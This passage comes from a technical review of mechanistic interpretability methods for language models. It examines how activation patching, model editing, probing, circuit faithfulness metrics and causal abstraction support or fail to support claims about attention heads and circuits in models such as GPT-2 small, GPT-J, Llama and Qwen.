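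This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes once its remaining part is rescaled, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions here. Their wider point still holds, though, that a part in the nullspace is not enough to show that a direction is wrong. Natural activations vary in directions that the next matrix discards, so a direction that follows this variation will often have a part in the nullspace.

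Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may encode only "give the other prompt's answer" and fail on every other fact. Makelov and colleagues say themselves that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. For IOI, Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reversed about 70% of predictions with a residual-stream direction and 4% with an MLP direction. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything.

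The two groups therefore agree closely on the IOI measurements but disagree about what counts as success. If success requires a direction to reverse predictions, DAS correctly rejected the MLP. Much circuit research instead measures changes in the logit difference, and a 46.7% fall would make the MLP look important.

Makelov and colleagues also disagree with Wu and colleagues about what a successful patch is evidence for. Makelov's group wants to know whether the model uses the patched direction in normal runs, while Wu's group treats any reliable control over behaviour as a discovery about the network's causal structure, including structure that is normally dormant. A mechanism claim is about normal runs, so a patch that depends on a dormant route doesn't support one, even if the patch is useful for controlling the model. It remains unresolved how often DAS finds such routes when researchers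 train and test it on varied examples.

### Editing a fact does not show where the model stores it

Researchers have also tried to confirm a mechanism's location by changing the model's weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is an important early test of this approach. It covers models of up to 6 billion parameters and is now mainly of historical interest, but its logical point still applies.

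Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, such as which country a university is in. They first used causal tracing, a form of denoising that adds noise to the subject's name and then restores clean MLP activations, in this case in windows of five layers. The tracing effect is the share of the correct answer's lost probability that this restoration recovers. They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. They edited nine layers, one per trial, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer.

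If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, layers with larger tracing effects should be easier to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Average editing success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Scores this close to the maximum left little variation within a layer for tracing results to predict. Even so, if editing works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

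Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a new vector promoting "Sweden" can outweigh an existing one promoting "Spain", whichever layer that one came from. Causal tracing measures which activations carry the fact during a run, while editing measures where a change can alter the answer. The weak correlation between tracing results and editing success therefore doesn't show that tracing is wrong.

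They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt. The last task most resembles causal tracing and showed the clearest relationship, but tracing still explained only about 3% of additional variance.

Later work strengthened the case against this inference. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any patch along one direction in an MLP, some ROME-like edit produces the same MLP output at the patched token, so an edit can work through a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extended the criticism to attention heads and truthfulness. It reports a search for the best intervention on each of 24 randomly chosen heads. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing a selected set of 16 heads, yet a probe could not read truthfulness accurately from any of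 the five. If about one random head in five can produce the behaviour, success with a particular head is weak evidence of where the behaviour normally comes from.

### Controls for false positives

Repeating an intervention on random heads tests whether the chosen heads are special. The random heads should come from the same layers, because sensitivity varies with depth, and the researcher should optimise the intervention equally hard for both groups. Otherwise the chosen heads could show a larger effect because of their position or the extra optimisation. Even a clear difference shows only that these heads matter more than others, since patching them could still disrupt a mechanism elsewhere.

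Inserting random activations tests whether an effect depends on the inserted content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took head outputs from runs in which Qwen2.5-0.5B solved arithmetic word problems step by step, and inserted them into runs where it answered directly. Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, so they patched a set of heads together. This moved the model towards its step-by-step behaviour, but random activations did not. Activations from a different problem had a weaker but noticeable effect, which suggests that part of the signal is not specific to one problem. That part could belong to the reasoning, or it could be something simpler, such as a tendency to output a number.

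A random activation is a useful control only if it resembles the real one in size and distribution. Otherwise, it may fail just because later layers can't process it. Shuffling the real change preserves its size, while using the same head's output from an unrelated prompt keeps the activation natural, so the two controls complement each other.

Neither control distinguishes a head that carries the answer from one that carries an earlier step. Researchers can test this with a same-answer donor, a prompt that has the same answer but differs in the variable of interest. Wang and colleagues used one to test the position signal in the S-inhibition heads. The donor's answer was still "Mary", yet the patch made the model prefer "John", so the heads were not simply carrying the answer.

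## What does each kind of evidence about a head support?

Claims about what a head does usually rest on several kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues called head 9.9 a name mover because path patching showed that it affects the logits, its attention weights showed that it reads from "Mary", and its value and output matrices copy names. Each result supports a different part of the claim, and none implies the others.

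*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims into three levels, taken from Pearl. An associational claim states that two things vary together, for example that a classifier can read the position of the repeated name from a head's output. An interventional claim states what happens, usually on average, when a researcher changes something in the model. A counterfactual claim states what would have happened in a single run if something had been different, for example that a model that answered "Mary" to a prompt would have answered "John" if head 9.6 had produced a different output. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level.

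Suppose a researcher replaces head 9.6's output with its output on a prompt where the names are swapped, and the model's answer changes. This supports the claim that intervening on 9.6 changes behaviour on prompts like those tested. It doesn't support calling 9.6 *the* mechanism, since other heads might do the same job, and it doesn't show that the effect would hold on other kinds of prompt.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional, because a counterfactual requires a model of everything that determined the original run. This requirement seems too strict for claims about components, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different output for head 9.6 and see what the transformer would have produced. The argument is stronger for averages, which don't show what would have happened in any single case. It is also stronger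 for claims about concepts, because a researcher has to know which activations hold the information that John is the giver before asking what the transformer would have done without it.

They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. For 99 claims (about 53%), the wording implied a higher level than the method could support, for example when a paper called the result of a patching experiment "the circuit". The figure falls to 47% without purely conventional phrases. These numbers describe how readers might understand the claims, not how many findings are false. Language models classified the claims under human oversight and agreed only moderately about the gaps (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

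### Positive and null results

The first three kinds of evidence in the table are associational, because the researcher only records or analyses ordinary runs. The other six are interventional.

| What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern: record which positions the head attends to | The head reads from those positions | An earlier layer may have copied the same information to a position that the head does attend to |
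| Linear probe: train a classifier on the head's output | A linear classifier can recover the variable from that output | The variable may be present in a non-linear form or spread over several heads |
| Direct effect on the logits: convert the head's output into logits with the model's final matrix | The output itself raises the right answer's score | The head may work through later components, as the S-inhibition heads do |
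| Ablation: remove the head's contribution | The answer depends on the head's output, or the replacement disrupts later layers | A backup may take over, or opposite effects may cancel in the average |
| Noising: insert the head's corrupted output into the clean run | The model relies on something in the output that differs between the prompts | Another component may supply the same information, or the two prompts may share it |
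| Denoising: insert the head's clean output into the corrupted run | The output can restore part of the behaviour | The head may need other components that are still corrupted |
| Path patching: change only what the head sends to one receiver | The head has an effect along the routes left open | The head may act along a route that the experiment holds fixed |
| Same-prompt repair: ablate the head everywhere, then restore its clean output at some positions | The output matters at those positions | The output may matter at other positions |
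| Transfer: insert the head's output from a prompt that asks for a different task | If the effect exceeds that of matched controls, the output helps select the task in a new context | The new prompt's own instruction may win, or the signal may be spread over many components |

### Information that the model may not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a successful probe may detect something correlated with the variable it was trained to predict, as word frequency is with part of speech, rather than the variable itself. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise. Researchers still often treat a probe's success as evidence that the model uses the variable.

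*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether a probe's direction points to what drives a model's behaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a probe that separates true statements from false ones into features. Ablating the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour relatively rarely. When the selection also accounted for how active each feature was, ablation changed behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. The probe therefore helped find features that affect behaviour, but its direction alone was not enough to identify them.

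*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in two-layer models with one head per layer. Probes could decode the brackets' nesting depth, but deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the single attention connection to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. The collapse is good evidence that the models need this connection. The near-zero effect is weaker evidence that they don't use depth, because Jiang's experiments showed that a variable can survive the deletion of a probe's directions.

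### Do the tests agree about the same head?

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass ablation, probing and repair also pass transfer. The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of short questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Each family contains opposing tasks, such as addition and subtraction. Pairing each model with each family gives 15 cells. Quirke's procedure had four steps:

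1. Set a head's output to zero at every position and measure the fall in the log probability of the right answer. Subtract the largest fall in any other family, so that heads needed for everything score low, and keep the five best heads.
2. Test whether a linear classifier can tell from the outputs of these heads which family, or which task within the family, the prompt belongs to.
3. Ablate the heads again, and restore their clean outputs either only in the prompt or only in the answer.
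4. Insert a head's output from a source prompt into a matched target prompt that asks for the opposite task, and measure whether the model moves towards the source's answer.

A shift towards the source's answer isn't enough to show that the task transferred, because the patch also copies everything else the head carries about the source prompt. Quirke repeated the transfer with two other kinds of source. A same-computation source has the same task as the target, so its effect can't come from switching the task. A same-answer source has a different task with the same answer, so an equally large effect suggests the patch carries something tied to the answer or the general context. Quirke also required the model's preferred answer to change, since a small shift in probability shows some influence but not a switch to another task.

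The ablation and probing results were mostly positive. With factual recall added as a comparison family, 13 of the 18 sets of five heads were clearly selective for their own family. Classifiers identified the family from a set's combined outputs with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.

The clock-time cell in Qwen looked especially promising. Ablating its five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely, while no other family lost more than 0.486. The leading head was L0H0, which is head 0 of layer 0. Restoring its clean output in the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, compared with 0.06 for restoring it in the answer. (Quirke's appendix gives the 0.82 for the second half of the prompt alone.)

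These results would make L0H0 a natural candidate for the head that signals whether to add or subtract. When Quirke moved its output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts, the log probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. The same-computation control produced an even larger rise of 1.338, and other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones. The patch therefore transferred general information about the source prompt, not specifically its operation. Without the control, the first rise would have looked like a successful transfer of addition. A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, so it isn't surprising that its output mainly reflects the words in the prompt.

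Quirke reports no confidence intervals for these transfer results, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 could be noise. Even if it is, the results don't support the claim that L0H0 carries addition, because that claim requires a larger effect than the control's.

The other heads that matter mainly in the prompt also failed to transfer a task:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired in the prompt | Change in log probability of the source's answer |
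|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | Rose, but the controls rose comparably |

Patching all five heads together in the two Mistral cells gave similar results. The full transfer test, with its matched controls, covered about 8 of the 15 cells. These included every model and every family, but not every combination of the two. Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the cells tested.

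### How much do the weaker tests add?

Restoring an ablated head's clean output at every position undoes the ablation, so full repair is guaranteed and adds no evidence beyond the ablation itself. Restoring the output only at prompt positions shows how the damage divides between the prompt and the answer, but not what information the output contains.

The probing results also don't fully support the argument, because transfer tests whether a head carries a particular task, while most of the reported accuracies are for recognising the family. In Mistral's comparison cell, probing the five heads together identified the family with 0.913 accuracy, but probing L8H1 identified the specific comparison with only 0.040 accuracy. In the date cell, probing L25H12 identified the specific task with 0.560 accuracy, close to chance for a choice between "before" and "after". It would be surprising if these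 two heads transferred a task that a classifier could barely read from them.

Llama's head L28H19 is a better case for the probe, because the probe identified the specific number property from it with an accuracy of 0.920. When Quirke patched the set of five heads that includes L28H19, the preferred answer changed in only 1.3% of cases. However, the patch covered the second half of the prompt, and L28H19 matters almost entirely in the answer. Quirke's results therefore show clearly that a head can matter in the prompt without transferring a task, but they are less convincing about heads from which the specific task is readable.

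Even the ablation results depend on the metric. Measured by log probability, the heads selected for arithmetic in Qwen looked specific to arithmetic. When Quirke counted wrong answers, ablating those heads caused errors on 9.2% of the arithmetic questions and up to 10.0% of the questions in other families, mostly those about clock times.

Quirke doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable signal for the task. MLPs or larger groups of heads could carry one, and the method's sensitivity checks covered different settings from the main tests.

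### Heads that do carry a task into new prompts

Function vectors, the summed average outputs of selected heads, show that transfer can work. Todd and colleagues built them from ten heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model. They tested it on prompts that contained only a query word and on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers.

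| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Query only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Query only | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and cover only queries that the model answered correctly given ten proper examples. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vector and a query but no examples was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The choice of heads matters, because adding the average of the whole residual stream raised GPT-J's accuracy on query-only prompts to just 9.5%.

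The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. This is strong evidence that the heads' combined output carries the task. It doesn't show that each of the ten heads does, because Todd and colleagues tested the sum of the heads' outputs.

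Several differences could explain why this worked and Quirke's patches did not. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the information specific to their wording, and adding a vector leaves the head's existing output in place. A query-only prompt also contains no competing task. In Qwen, Quirke found that a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no success when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite.

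However, a vector can sometimes override the task stated in the prompt. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", and the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations containing the opposite of x from 2.4% to 52.7%. Their scoring was fairly lenient, since the opposite could appear anywhere in the next five tokens.

### Different criteria select different heads

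Researchers also use these tests to decide which heads to study, and different tests select different heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads only as heads that copy repeated sequences, but argues that they contribute heavily to in-context learning more generally. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

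One study of 12 models gave every head two scores. The induction score is associational because it is based on the head's attention pattern on repeated random tokens. The function-vector score is interventional because it is the head's average indirect effect. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by one score had no member in common with the top 2% by the other. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated, and in most models the top heads by one score were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

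This correlation can confound an ablation study. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks that the prompt demonstrates with examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared any induction head that was also a top function-vector head, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as it did when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. They selected heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, which guards against overfitting. The function-vector score still has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the same kind of performance as the final test.

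The result was different under the metric used in the original work on induction heads, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Which heads matter therefore depends on how the researcher defines in-context learning. It can also change during training, since some function-vector heads had high induction scores early on but not later.

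Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared patching with a measure of what heads represent. They used seven relations, such as "opposite" and "plural", in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a head a high score if its outputs are more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different ones, whatever the format. The table shows how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings:

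| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Shared heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 13 |

The top heads mostly differ, but the rankings are not independent. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so two random sets of 100 would have about two in common.

Opiełka and colleagues then built function vectors from the heads selected by patching and concept vectors from those selected by RSA. They added the vectors for "opposite" to prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation. For the query "salty" in Llama-3.1-70B, these tokens gained the most probability:

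| Format that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in French "sucré" (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation. Vectors for the same relation from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. This qualifies Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors work across prompt formats. Their 20 alternative templates changed the labels and separators around the examples, a smaller change than switching language or question type.

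Concept vectors were more consistent but usually weaker, and they had very little effect when the prompt contained only a query. Patching did not select the concept heads even when Opiełka and colleagues patched from one format into another. They suggest that these heads might detect a task that the function-vector heads then carry out, or might belong to a backup circuit. If they are backups, patching one head at a time could have missed their causal role.

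Pinier and colleagues found some evidence that heads selected by RSA do matter. In 17 models, they ranked heads on the abstract-pattern task in three ways: by patching effect (estimated by attribution patching in most models), by how consistently each head represented the pattern, and by how closely its outputs resembled brain activity in people doing the same task. They then ablated heads in the order of each ranking by setting them to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating the same number of random heads.

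| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random ablation (percentage points) | Share of heads ablated at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Resemblance to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Removing heads in the order of the pattern ranking was worse than removing them at random in all 17 models. The task differed from the one Opiełka and colleagues used, and the ablations were large (12.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-70B is 640 heads), so the results are evidence about the rankings, not about the role of any single head. A head's resemblance to brain activity was almost unrelated to its patching effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

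Criteria for selecting heads can disagree even when they all concern attention. *Gaze Heads* (2026) compares three ways of finding the heads that determine which part of an image a model describes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one pair of top-ten lists shared a single head, and the other two pairs shared none. The paper's own criterion worked best for steering attention through small numbers of heads.

A head's attention pattern can make the head look important when it isn't. Pinier and colleagues identified heads that attend to the symbol appearing only once in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is the answer in that example. Ablating 800 of these heads in Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while ablating 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

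Other heads attend mainly to repeated symbols. Ablating 130 of these lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, but the outputs of the later concept heads still contained enough information for a classifier to identify the pattern with 100% accuracy.

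## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour explain it?

Evidence about single heads does not show whether a proposed circuit accounts for the whole behaviour. To check this, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with the full model. A close match shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself under that ablation. To explain the behaviour, the circuit must also contain the parts that the model uses, and the researcher's account of what those parts represent must be correct.

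### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their IOI circuit. Let F(M) be the mean logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the mean logit difference that remains after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit C. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires a small gap between them:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

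Completeness is meant to catch redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two separate subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and either can do the task. C₁ alone would be perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore ablate the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

The score should be small for every subset K of the circuit. If C₁ is the proposed circuit and K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full model still does the task with C₂, so the score is large.

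The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, gave small scores. In their hardest test, Wang and colleagues built a subset K one node at a time, choosing each node to make the score as large as possible. The circuit failed this test, because the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no obvious interpretation.

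Minimality requires every node v in the circuit to matter once some set K of other nodes is gone:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K allows for similar heads that can replace one another. Every node in the IOI circuit reached at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is an easy requirement to meet, since the researcher can choose the K that makes v look most important.

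Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the larger circuit, even though it omits heads with strong effects, such as head 10.7. A head's absence from a faithful circuit is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't use the head. Tests with random subsets showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

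### How the score depends on the test

Two studies from 2024 examined how much such scores depend on the experimental setup. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices a researcher has to make, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

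On the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores than the original 87%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than when ablating only at those outside the circuit. Ablating edges at specific positions, the combination that best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores can be much further from a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 is perfect.

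The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied widely between prompts, so the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not in many individual cases.

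A compiled Tracr model shows that some of these differences are about what counts as the task. The model reports the proportion of x's among the tokens so far. One edge into its attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge look essential. Miller and colleagues scored three automated searches against the edges that matter under resample ablation, which the searches used or approximated. All three recovered the circuits of both Tracr models perfectly. The poor results that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC on these programs therefore came from a mismatch between two definitions of the correct circuit.

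*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. The independence test requires the score of the model without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's score. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and removes one of the added edges, to measure the effect of removing an irrelevant edge. Removing any edge of the original circuit must have a larger effect than most such removals.

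| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than some of the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real problems. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

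Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, probably because even a random circuit that large usually lacks some edge that matters. Shi and colleagues also found that under resample ablation, but not zero ablation, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the full model. They therefore warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it.

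### Testing what the parts represent

None of these tests checks what the heads represent. Swapping the labels "duplicate token" and "S-inhibition" in the circuit diagram would not change any of the scores.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, does test the labels. If a head carries only one feature of the prompt, its outputs on any two prompts that share the feature should be interchangeable. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a random prompt with the same feature, and checks whether the behaviour persists. The full method repeats this along every path, so that each component's inputs also come from prompts that match only in the ways that matter under the hypothesis.

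Wang and colleagues' test of the S-inhibition heads amounts to one step of this method. If these heads carried only the position of the repeated name, patching them from a prompt with a different name in that position would change nothing, but it roughly halved the logit difference. The hypothesis identifies the right heads but is wrong about what they carry.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the full method often impractical. The test can also be too easy to pass. If the hypothesis is that a head carries the entire prompt, no two different prompts count as equivalent, so there is nothing to swap and the hypothesis can't fail.

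Causal abstraction compares the model with a complete algorithm. For IOI, a simple algorithm could store the position P where the repeated name first appeared, then output the name in the other position. If the prompt begins "Mary and John" and repeats "John", P is "second" and the answer is "Mary". In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on this base prompt and on a source prompt where P is, for example, "first", then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds P from the source run into the base run. Changing P to "first" in the algorithm changes its answer to "John", and the model's answer should change to "John" too. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

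The information about P may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that expresses the activation h in new coordinates and reserves some of them for P. They replace the values of P's coordinates with those from the source prompt, then convert back with φ⁻¹. Most studies, including those that use distributed alignment search (DAS), restrict φ to linear functions.

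### More than one explanation can pass

More than one explanation of the same behaviour can get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which produce different intermediate results.

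Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often had more than one consistent interpretation. When the researchers started from algorithms instead of circuits, more than one reached an IIA of 1, and each of those fitted several places in the network.

Two explanations can differ without conflicting, as when one describes single neurons and the other whole layers. Méloux and colleagues therefore compared explanations of the same behaviour that used the same kind of simplification, and counted them as incompatible only if they involved different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to detect a wrong explanation. A language task provides many more inputs, but a language model also contains far more candidate circuits, so it is unclear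 how many rival explanations would pass the same tests in GPT-2 small.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If φ can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. A flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the prompt from the activation, compute P, and store the result in its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return some activation that makes the later layers give the predicted answer.

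Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on IOI, a task they can't do. The smallest trained Pythia models can't do it either, but they also aligned with an algorithm for it. A high IIA from a powerful map is therefore no evidence that the model carries out the algorithm.

### How researchers could choose between explanations

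A researcher who allows any map φ will always find a mechanism. One reply is to allow only linear maps, to which Sutter and colleagues note their result doesn't apply. But this assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and there is good evidence that some variables are not stored that way, so the researcher may miss a real mechanism. Linear maps can also mislead, since the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found was linear.

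Reporting how complex a map must be to reach a given score may help. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough to reach perfect IIA on IOI as training progressed. A simple map that works in the trained model and fails in a random one is better evidence than a high score alone, because the map is less likely to be producing the result by itself. Researchers still have no agreed way to decide when a map is too complex.

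A second reply is to test the explanation on cases that played no part in finding it. Because the IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would confuse the model. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence instead mentioned "John", the name that was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

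This supports the claim that the model relies on duplication, but it doesn't test the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. Any account in which the model detects repetition would also predict the same failure. New prompts can distinguish between two explanations only if the explanations predict different results on them.

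Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, provided that each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people change it. That is reasonable if the purpose is control, but it can't support a claim that the model lacks a certain mechanism, because finding one adequate explanation doesn't rule out the others. For readers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and a framework that requires several kinds of evidence to agree.

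### Do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often use a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of an argument for the causal claim. In their words, "validation is not identification". Identifying a mechanism here means showing that the evidence supports it under stated assumptions. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant ones, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

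This idea comes from econometrics, where researchers have to state the assumptions they use to get a causal estimate from observational data. In a transformer, researchers can measure the effect of a patch directly, but they still need assumptions to get from "this patch changed the answer" to "this is how the model finds the answer".

Lin and Liu first audited the full texts of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three partly separated them, and two, both mainly about how validation can fail, kept them separate.

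In a second audit, two independent coders assessed 30 papers. They coded none as having a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 as substituting validation for identification, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the zero is almost no evidence about the full texts. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether papers disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

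The first audit has problems too. Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random, and one person coded them all. They recorded no test in the IOI paper that could have counted against its claims, although Wang and colleagues reported searching for and finding sets of heads that showed their circuit was incomplete. Lin and Liu say their position doesn't depend on how common the problem is, and the work on non-unique explanations supports that position better than the audits do.

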